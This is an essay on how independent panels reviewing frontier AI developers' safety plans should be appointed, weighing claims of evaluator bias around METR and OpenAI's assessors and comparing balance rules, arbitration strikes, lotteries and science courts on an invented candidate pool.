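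A developer could not easily submit its safety plan to either panel, because it would be risky to share trade secrets and instructions for making weapons with forty people from around the world or with a representative of every interested government. But these examples show that nominations can be divided among many parties, and that rules limiting members from a single institution are easy to write.

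### The charge that evaluators come from one network

Some critics think that the evaluators all belong to one movement. Kevin Bass (2026), a commentator on X, makes this accusation unusually strongly. He writes that the people at the organisations around METR come from one community and "just shuffle between organizations", in an "ideological monoculture". He also claims that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7 billion and provides most of these organisations' money. He concludes that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll".

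The claim about a payroll conflicts with METR's published terms. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review and says this is its standard policy. It has other funding, including commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. The free computing credits are a benefit, but METR used them to examine OpenAI's own models.

Bass also has an indirect stake in mind. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, which Good Ventures funds, appears to have recommended about $1.5 million for the center. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. The $1.5 million is about 2 per cent of the $71 million METR raised in 2026, so who its recent donors are matters much more. If foundations with large holdings of Anthropic shares gave most of the 2026 money, METR's staff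 might worry about their funders' wealth. Under the National Academies' rules, such a tie would probably call for disclosure but not exclusion, because it is indirect.

His theory is also hard to test against METR's verdicts. He could read a mild report on Anthropic as METR protecting the value of the shares, and an alarming one as feeding the fear that, in his view, makes Anthropic's models seem impressive and brings on the regulation the company wants. Team B's reading of the 1972 missile defence treaty was hard to test for the same reason.

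The claim about a community has better support. METR grew out of a group that Christiano founded to work on the danger of uncontrolled AI, and Redwood has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Staff move between these organizations and the AI developers. When Balesni and Korbak co-wrote a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, Balesni worked at Apollo and Korbak at Britain's AI Security Institute. Both later joined OpenAI.

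A review panel can be stacked toward one view even if nobody planned it and every choice was sensible. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to spend their careers testing for the danger, and foundations that expect it are more likely to fund them. A company that looks for the most experienced evaluators will therefore find many people with similar priors.

The network is not uniform, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party audits of the leading AI companies. Its co-authors include Bengio and staff of METR and Apollo, but also Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and has criticised many proposals to regulate AI. People who see a need for auditors can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

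METR questioned the method of a risk report by Anthropic but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This verdict should reassure readers who suspect METR of exaggerating danger, but much less so those who suspect it of going easy on Anthropic.

### The charge that developers pick friendly reviewers

The opposite accusation is that developers choose reviewers who will not cause trouble, or set terms that prevent it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve team members in many cases, choose which staff assessors interview, and "dictate different terms to each assessor". The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Most of the terms the article describes also appear in the assessors' own announcements.

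Some safety researchers have made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. She objected that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes her comments and OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

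OpenAI's reply is fair about standards, but Altman had promised access like an employee's, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mother Jones adds that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledges.

These complaints are mostly about access. There is less evidence that OpenAI picked assessors for being friendly. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise, but he calls all four assessors good picks. He has long worried about catastrophe from AI, so he would probably notice if OpenAI had chosen only optimists, though he might be slower to notice a panel that leaned toward his own views.

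Goodfire is the most doubtful of the four. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He describes the arrangement as much like contract work. Goodfire's refusal means it is not obviously eager to please, but its owners could still have a reason to be gentle if they might sell later at a price that could depend on good relations.

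METR has acknowledged a milder form of pressure. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, it wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate future incidents. It said this affected its judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since most readers would not otherwise have known. The footnote is good evidence that the power to choose the next reviewer can influence the current one.

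A company could end up with lenient reviewers even if it never looked for them. Suppose half of the qualified evaluators are strict and report a serious problem in 60 per cent of their reviews, and the other half are lenient and do so in 20 per cent. If the company does not rehire anyone who has reported a serious problem, 40 per cent of the strict evaluators and 80 per cent of the lenient ones remain after one review each, so a third of those left are strict. After three reviews each, 6.4 per cent of the strict evaluators and 51.2 per cent of the lenient ones remain, so only one in nine is strict.

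OpenAI has not treated METR this way. In August, METR published an unflattering account of the July attack, and OpenAI chose it again in November. But this is only one case, and OpenAI was under great public pressure at the time, so dropping the best-known evaluator would have looked bad. Whom OpenAI chooses when the public is paying less attention will be a better test.

Accenture is outside the network that Bass describes, but it does business with the company it evaluates. METR takes no fees from developers, but it comes from a community that worries about catastrophe. A developer that replaced METR with a consulting firm to satisfy critics of that community would strengthen the case of critics who object to commercial ties. Few organisations avoid both problems and know how to test the most advanced models.

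### The arrangements compared

In the table, "views" means a reviewer's opinions about how dangerous AI is. The entries for the California bills describe what legislators proposed in 2025.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewers | Who can refuse | Written criteria | Are views considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | OpenAI or the reviewers | None in METR's account | No sign of it |
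| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic or the evaluators | Include expertise and independence, with no shareholding | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | OpenAI or the assessors | Screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | Only a wish for "diverse expertise and approaches" |
| White House accord | Each company | The company or the auditor | "Independent" and "external" | No |
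| British and American institutes | Government officials | Developers can withhold access | Civil service hiring rules | Not formally, though some early leaders had strong public views |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer or the evaluator | Expertise, information security, confidentiality, independence | No |
| Experts under the EU's AI Act | European Commission | The Commission or the expert | Expertise, independence from developers; gender and geography for the scientific panel | No |
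| California's AB 1405 | Whoever hires the auditor | The same | Enrolment with a state agency | No |
| California's SB 813 | Attorney general designates certifiers, and developers apply to them | The attorney general | Include independence from the industry | No |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General recommends 40 people | General Assembly | Expertise, disciplines, geography, gender, limits on shared nationality and affiliation | No |
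| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | About 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Each nominator decides for its own seat | Left to the nominators | Not formally, but governments can send people who share their views |

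## Rules for appointing a mixed panel

Team B's organisers had no rule for mixing opinions. Governments, arbitration services and citizens' assemblies have such rules, but each rule fails in a different way. Applying them all to the same invented pool of candidates makes them easier to compare.

### Twelve candidates for five seats

Suppose twelve people are willing to review a safety plan. Before reading it, each privately writes down the chance that it will fail. Their answers are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and the organiser has to choose five of the people.

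The median of the panel's five estimates predicts how it would vote if members relied only on their priors. If members approve any plan they think has less than a 10 per cent chance of failing, a majority approves when the median is below 10 per cent.

Three candidates have knowledge that nobody else in the pool has. The *builder*, at 0.5 per cent, has designed safeguards like the ones in the plan. The *biologist*, at 25 per cent, understands the danger the safeguards are meant to guard against. The *breaker*, at 60 per cent, has defeated more such safeguards than anyone else.

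If an organiser picks the five most worried candidates, the panel has a median of 40 per cent and leaves out the builder. Picking the five least worried lowers the median to 1 per cent and leaves out the biologist and the breaker.

### A legal duty of balance

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires committees that advise the federal government to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the functions they perform. Congress exempted committees set up or used by the CIA, so the law did not cover Team B. It also does not cover a panel that an AI company appoints to advise itself.

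Under the regulations, an agency decides which viewpoints and skills a committee needs, then searches widely for candidates. A technical committee should include people with relevant experience. Outsiders who think a committee is unbalanced can sue, though judges give agencies much discretion.

The law faced a severe test in June 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He had called them a "rubber stamp" for industry, according to *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026). He announced the first replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

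Federal judge Brian Murphy (2026) found on 16 March 2026, in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, that the groups were likely to win. He thought that at most six of the 15 members then on the committee had meaningful experience with vaccines. Those six apparently included two recent appointees whose qualifications he assumed because they had joined after the groups filed their motion.

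Kennedy also departed from the usual selection process, which took about two years. The committee's staff would e-mail 30 partner organisations, past members, professional bodies and universities, and a steering committee would review the applications. Kennedy's appointments took less than four months, even by the most generous count, and the government published no formal call for candidates.

The medical groups had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines, but Murphy based his finding on expertise and procedure. He reasoned that a committee of non-experts does not represent any points of view within the expert community. This approach sensibly avoids having a judge rule on scientific opinions, but it does not ensure that the experts on a panel hold different views. Most of Team B would probably have passed a test of expertise, and so would a panel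 of five distinguished AI researchers who all expected a catastrophe.

The new committee had some dissenters, but the majority could still decide the verdict without them. In December 2025 the committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending routine hepatitis B vaccination for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus.

Murphy took his standard of relevant expertise partly from the committee's charter and membership balance plan, both of which the government writes. In December 2025 the government dropped the regulation that had required committees to have such a plan. The CDC has since adopted a charter with broader membership criteria, according to Pkhakadze (2026), in *CDC vaccine advisory panel revises charter, broadens membership criteria and review scope*. Critics quoted in the headline of CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* fear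 that outcome. A lawyer for the medical groups told Owermohle and colleagues that any new committee would still have to satisfy the Act. Even so, an appointing authority will find it easier to meet criteria that it can rewrite.

Enforcing the duty also had a drawback, because the committee could no longer meet after Murphy suspended 13 appointments. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that Moderna's new flu vaccine won approval in August 2026, but private insurers did not have to cover it without the committee's recommendation. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". They were arguing a case, but the committee had indeed stopped working.

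An appeals court heard the dispute on 6 October. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to tell what harm the suspension was meant to address, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Malone and Malone's account of the hearing in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* is partisan, since Robert Malone is one of the suspended members. By their account, another judge asked whether the paediatricians would still be injured if the committee adopted the exact recommendation they wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. That answer fits the purpose of the Act, since a stacked panel can reach the right verdict by luck, but American courts usually require a more concrete injury before they intervene.

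Earlier attempts to enforce balance have not stopped new administrations from dismissing their predecessors' advisers. Malone and Malone's *ACIP Goes Back to Court* notes that the Environmental Protection Agency removed the members of two science committees in 2021. Some of the dismissed advisers sued, claiming a lack of balance, and a court rejected their claims. The next administration replaced the members again in 2025.

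In the invented pool, a duty of balance rules out very little. Suppose an organiser reads it as requiring at least one member from the lowest four candidates, one from the middle four and one from the highest four. The organiser can still appoint candidates with priors of 0.1, 8, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, whose median of 40 per cent is the same as that of the five most worried candidates. The organiser could instead appoint candidates with priors of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 25 per cent, whose median is 1 per cent. A duty to include every view therefore needs a limit on how many seats any one range of priors can take. The law is mainly useful because it lets somebody outside the process demand reasons for the choice.

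### Members named by each side

In commercial and investment arbitration, each party often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to preside. For a panel of five, the boosters and the alarmists could each name two members, and those four would agree on a chair.

If the chair's prior lies between those of the two pairs of members, it is the panel's median. With the four members at 0.1, 0.5, 60 and 80 per cent, a chair at 5 per cent makes the median 5, and a chair at 15 makes it 15. The other four members offset each other, so in a close case the chair alone decides the verdict.

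The record of arbitration is consistent with this. Albert Jan van den Berg, himself an arbitrator, examined about 150 investment rulings in *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration* (2011). He found 34 dissents, almost all of which favoured the party that had appointed the dissenter. The arbitrators may not have been dishonest, since parties look for arbitrators who already see things their way. But readers learn little from the vote of a member named by one side unless that member votes against that side.

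The rule keeps some expertise that other rules lose. The boosters will probably want the builder and the alarmists the breaker, because each can explain a case well. Neither side needs to pick the most extreme candidates, since replacing a candidate at 0.1 with one at 2 would not move the median. Most of the lost expertise is in the middle of the pool, where only one person gets a seat. The biologist is appointed only if the alarmists prefer her to the candidates at 40 and 80.

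Choosing the chair is the weak point of this rule. Because so much depends on the choice, both sides will search each candidate's past statements for signs of a leaning, and they may agree only on someone who has never published an opinion on the subject. That favours people who know little or hide what they think. If the four cannot agree, someone else has to appoint the chair and gets most of the power the rule was meant to divide.

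### Striking names from a list

Arbitration services avoid this search for consensus with another method. In many American labour disputes, the employer and the union receive a list of seven names and strike them in turn until one is left. In veto-rank, a common variant, both parties strike names at the same time and rank the rest. The remaining candidate with the best combined ranking gets the job.

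The economists De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) studied veto-rank in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*. With five names, each party strikes two. If the parties have exactly opposite preferences, each removes the other's favourites and the middle candidate remains. The rule causes problems when their preferences partly agree.

Suppose a developer ranks five candidates A, B, C, D, E, while its critics rank them B, A, C, D, E. Either A or B would suit both sides. But if the developer expects the critics to strike the two candidates they like least, it can secure A by striking B. The critics can secure B in the same way by striking A. If both sides try this and use their other strike on E, the job goes to C, whom both like less than A or B.

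The economists proposed *shortlisting* instead. One party picks three of the five names, and the other chooses one of the three. In this example the developer could shortlist A, D and E, and the critics would take A. When the parties rank the candidates in opposite orders, the first shortlists its three favourites and the second picks the middle candidate of the five. In the economists' laboratory experiments shortlisting did better than veto-rank, as their theory predicted. Going first can be an advantage, so the parties should toss a coin to decide who does. Because shortlisting chooses one person, it is a good way to pick the chair in the previous rule.

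Striking names also helps the side that knows the candidates best. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) studied disputes between American brokerage firms and their customers, in which both sides could strike names. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were about 40 per cent more likely to be selected than those who favoured consumers. Firms meet the same arbitrators many times, while most customers go through arbitration once. AI developers also meet the same evaluators repeatedly, so they would have the same advantage over a campaign group new to the process.

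To fill five seats from the pool of twelve, each side strikes three names. If the boosters strike the candidates with estimates of 40, 60 and 80 per cent and the alarmists strike those at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent, six candidates remain, at 2, 3, 5, 8, 15 and 25 per cent. The organiser then removes one by lot. The panel's median estimate is 8 per cent if the candidate removed is one of the lowest three, and 5 per cent otherwise.

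This result is stable, and under a 10 per cent rule the panel starts out ready to approve the plan whichever name comes out. But the builder and the breaker are both gone, and the sides can do more damage without giving anything up. The boosters need to keep the candidate at 8 per cent, but they can strike any three of the five above without changing the two possible medians. They would naturally strike the people whose arguments are hardest to answer, including the breaker and the biologist. The alarmists can also remove the builder without giving anything up. A list with free strikes therefore protects the median but reduces the panel's knowledge.

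### Stratified lotteries

A lottery stops both sides from targeting anyone. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a public question, usually invite a large random sample and draw the members from those who volunteer. They set quotas for traits such as age, sex and education so that the panel resembles the population. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) repeats the figure that more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries hold such assemblies.

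Because of the quotas, the organiser may have to pick volunteers with a scarce combination of traits almost every time and hardly ever pick certain others. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, showed that methods then in use could leave some volunteers with very little chance of selection. Their algorithm finds panels that satisfy every quota, then sets the odds among those panels so that the volunteer least likely to be picked has as high a chance as possible.

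The quota could apply to reviewers' priors. A random draw of five from the twelve candidates, without a quota, can produce 792 panels, and 240 of them (30 per cent) have a median prior below 3 per cent or above 15 per cent. An unlucky draw could therefore produce an unbalanced panel even if nobody intended it.

Another rule is to divide the candidates into a low, a middle and a high group of four, give two groups two seats each and the third group one, and draw lots for which group gets only one. Every candidate then has a 5 in 12 chance of a seat. The median always comes from the middle group, and it is equally likely to be 3, 5, 8 or 15 per cent. This rule removes the extreme outcomes, but the result still depends partly on luck. In a quarter of the draws the median is 15 per cent, and the panel starts out ready to reject a plan that it would otherwise approve.

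The panel's expertise would also depend on luck. Only about one panel in 24 would include all three of the builder, the biologist and the breaker, and 15 per cent would include none of them.

Candidates also have a reason to misstate their priors. If three people are competing for two seats in the high group and five for one seat in the low group, a booster who claims to be worried raises his chance of a seat from 20 per cent to at least 50. Volunteers for citizens' assemblies face the same temptation. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) proposes a way to set each volunteer's chance of selection so that nobody's is very small and nobody can gain much by lying. Organisers also need substitutes for members who drop out, and *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose them. Substitutes matter more for a panel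 of five than for an assembly of a hundred, because losing one person can shift the panel's median prior.

The public has to understand the draw to trust it. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes that selection algorithms are hard for laypeople to follow, and that the better-known method, stratified sampling, works only with a single trait and exact quotas. An expert panel can accept that limit. If the organiser sorts candidates only by their prior for the plan's main danger, anyone can check the draw with twelve slips of paper.

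### Opposed advocates before separate judges

Under all these rules, the same five people supply the arguments and give the verdict. In 1976, the year of Team B, a presidential task force led by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed separating the two jobs in a "science court". Advocates for each side would list their factual claims, and the other side would accept or challenge each one. The advocates would then question each other in front of judges. The judges would be capable scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the matter. They would publish their findings of fact but recommend no policy.

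The federal government never held a science court. In Minnesota, a plan to use one in a dispute over a power line collapsed before any hearing, partly because the sides disagreed about which questions it should consider. Opponents of the line wanted to argue about whether the region needed it, which was not purely a matter of fact. Reviewers of a safety plan should expect a similar disagreement, since a developer will want to discuss how well its filter works, while critics may want to ask whether the developer should release the model at all.

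Advocates for opposing sides can also distort the evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had law students act as lawyers gathering facts about a case. Students who represented one party searched harder when the early evidence was against that party. The extra searching can make a weak case look stronger than the full set of facts justifies. Judges should therefore see the underlying data as well as what each advocate chose from it.

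In the pool of twelve, the organiser could appoint the candidates with estimates of 0.1, 0.5, 60 and 80 per cent as advocates. The judges would be the four candidates nearest the middle, at 3, 5, 8 and 15 per cent, and a fifth chosen by coin toss between those at 2 and 25 per cent. The judges' median estimate before the hearing would be 5 or 8 per cent, depending on the toss. The builder and the breaker could still speak but would not vote, and the biologist could appear as a witness if she is not a judge. This takes nine people instead of five, and more of everyone's time.

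| Rule | A possible panel | Median | What the panel loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most worried | 15, 25, 40, 60, 80 | 40% | The builder |
| At least one member from each third of the pool | 0.1, 8, 40, 60, 80 | 40% here; anything from 1% to 40% | Here, the builder and the biologist |
| Two named by each side, who choose a chair | 0.1, 0.5, 5, 60, 80 | The chair's figure, here 5% | Here, the biologist, and most of the middle |
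| Three struck by each side, one removed by lot | 2, 3, 5, 8, 15 | 5% or 8% | The builder and the breaker, and here the biologist |
| Stratified lottery | 0.5, 2, 8, 25, 40 | 3%, 5%, 8% or 15% | Here, the breaker; each expert misses 7 draws in 12 |
| Advocates before separate judges | 2, 3, 5, 8, 15 as judges | 5% or 8% | The votes of the builder and breaker, but not their arguments |

### One safety plan, from the pool to the report

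The rules work better together. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that knows a lot about biology. In its safety plan, the developer claims that a filter lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, that staff will cut off any suspicious account within an hour, and that the remaining danger is acceptable.

The organiser should be somebody other than the developer and should begin by separating the claims that a test can settle from those that need judgment. Tests can settle the claims about the filter and the response time. Testers from both camps agree beforehand on each test and on what would count as a failure. If the filter stops all of 3,000 independent attempts, the claim about the filter looks sound, since a filter that missed 1 in 1,000 would let at least one through about 95 per cent of the time. The panel judges whether the attempts resembled those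 of a skilled attacker and whether the remaining danger is acceptable. It also takes any question that the two camps can't agree is testable.

Next, candidates with a conflict of interest leave the pool. The rest write down their priors for the specific harm, as described earlier, before they see the plan. Someone independent of the developer keeps the figures sealed until the verdict.

Each camp then names two advocates. If they choose the candidates at 0.1, 0.5, 60 and 80 per cent, eight remain, at 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 15, 25 and 40 per cent. The organiser draws two judges from the lower four and two from the upper four, then tosses a coin to decide which half the fifth comes from. Neither camp can strike anyone. The panel's starting median is 5 or 8 per cent in three-quarters of the draws, and 3 or 15 per cent in the others.

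Three judges from one half could still outvote the other two, so a verdict to approve or reject should need four votes, which neither half can reach alone. With a 10 per cent line, four judges would agree in only a quarter of the draws if nobody changed their mind. In the other draws, the panel reports a split unless the evidence persuades somebody. The organiser must settle in advance who decides after a split and whether the release waits in the meantime. Otherwise, the side that benefits from delay, or from avoiding it, has a reason to block agreement.

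The organiser should pair advocates of similar seniority at the hearing. In 1976 the CIA sent junior analysts to face generals and professors, and a developer could make the reverse mistake by sending its chief scientist against a graduate student. The organiser can also pay for staff on both sides, put the main questions in writing and allow a week for each answer.

All advocates and judges should also see the same documents, models and test logs for the same number of days. The judges, not the developer, should choose which employees to interview. If the developer has to withhold something for security reasons, it should withhold it from both sides, and the report should note the omission.

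After the hearing, the judges write down their estimates separately, discuss them, and then write down their estimates again. The report prints both sets alongside the sealed priors. If every judge moved in the same direction from the prior before the discussion, the evidence probably caused the shift, whereas a shift that appears only after the discussion may be due to one persuasive member.

Dissents should appear in the same document as the verdict. Dissenters should have as much space as they reasonably need, and neither the majority nor the developer should be able to edit what they write. Otherwise, dissenters can only publish a separate statement that readers may never see, or leak their objections. The developer may remove trade secrets from a dissent only on the same grounds as from the main text.

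Finally, each judge and advocate records some predictions that can be checked within a year. For this plan, they might predict whether an outsider will publish a way round the filter, and how many accounts the monitoring staff will miss in an audit. The organiser scores the predictions and keeps the results for choosing later panels. One plan yields too few predictions to rank anybody, but after ten plans the record will show whether an evaluator always expects disaster or never does.

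### What the rules cannot fix

Any appointment rule can produce a skewed panel if the pool of candidates is skewed. Suppose the candidates at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent never applied, and people at 30, 50 and 70 took their places. If each side again strikes the three names furthest from its own view, the remaining candidates are at 8, 15, 25, 30, 40 and 50. The median is now 25 or 30 per cent instead of 5 or 8, although the procedure looks just as fair. This is a serious problem for AI, where many experienced evaluators come from one network.

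The organiser can reduce the skew by using outside figures, such as published surveys of researchers, to set the groups, and by refusing to start until each group has enough candidates. This requires active recruitment, like the mailings the vaccine committee used to send to partner organisations. Spending two years on recruitment would be far too slow for a model release, so the organiser should build a standing pool and draw from it when a plan arrives. People will still argue about which survey to use, but publishing the whole pool's priors lets readers see how a different choice would have changed the panel.

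The best experts may be partisans, and shutting them out can do more harm than good, as Li found with medical grants. Giving them the advocate's role keeps most of the benefit. Their opinions matter less on checkable questions, because someone else can repeat the test. A charge of partisanship can also be used to remove a whole panel. Kennedy accused the old vaccine advisers of serving industry and used that charge to remove all 17 at once. An organiser should be able to remove members only individually, for a stated conflict of interest or failure of duty, and members should stay until qualified successors are ready. Otherwise a panel can stop working, as the vaccine committee did.

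The sides may be hard to define. A labour dispute has an employer and a union, but nobody is entitled to speak for everyone who worries about AI, and the developer is not the only optimist. The organiser can avoid appointing spokesmen by letting the candidates below the pool's median elect two advocates and those above it elect two. This does not represent people who object on other grounds, such as those who think the company should not build such models at any level of risk. They can submit written evidence, but they could fairly complain that the panel's question left them out.

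A small panel can represent only a few sides. Ebadian and Micha note that the number of quotas can grow exponentially when a panel has to represent every combination of traits. For example, high, middling and low priors for each of three harms make 27 combinations, too many for five seats. If a plan covers both biological weapons and loss of control over the model, the organiser does better to appoint separate judges for each, because one person's priors for the two may differ widely.
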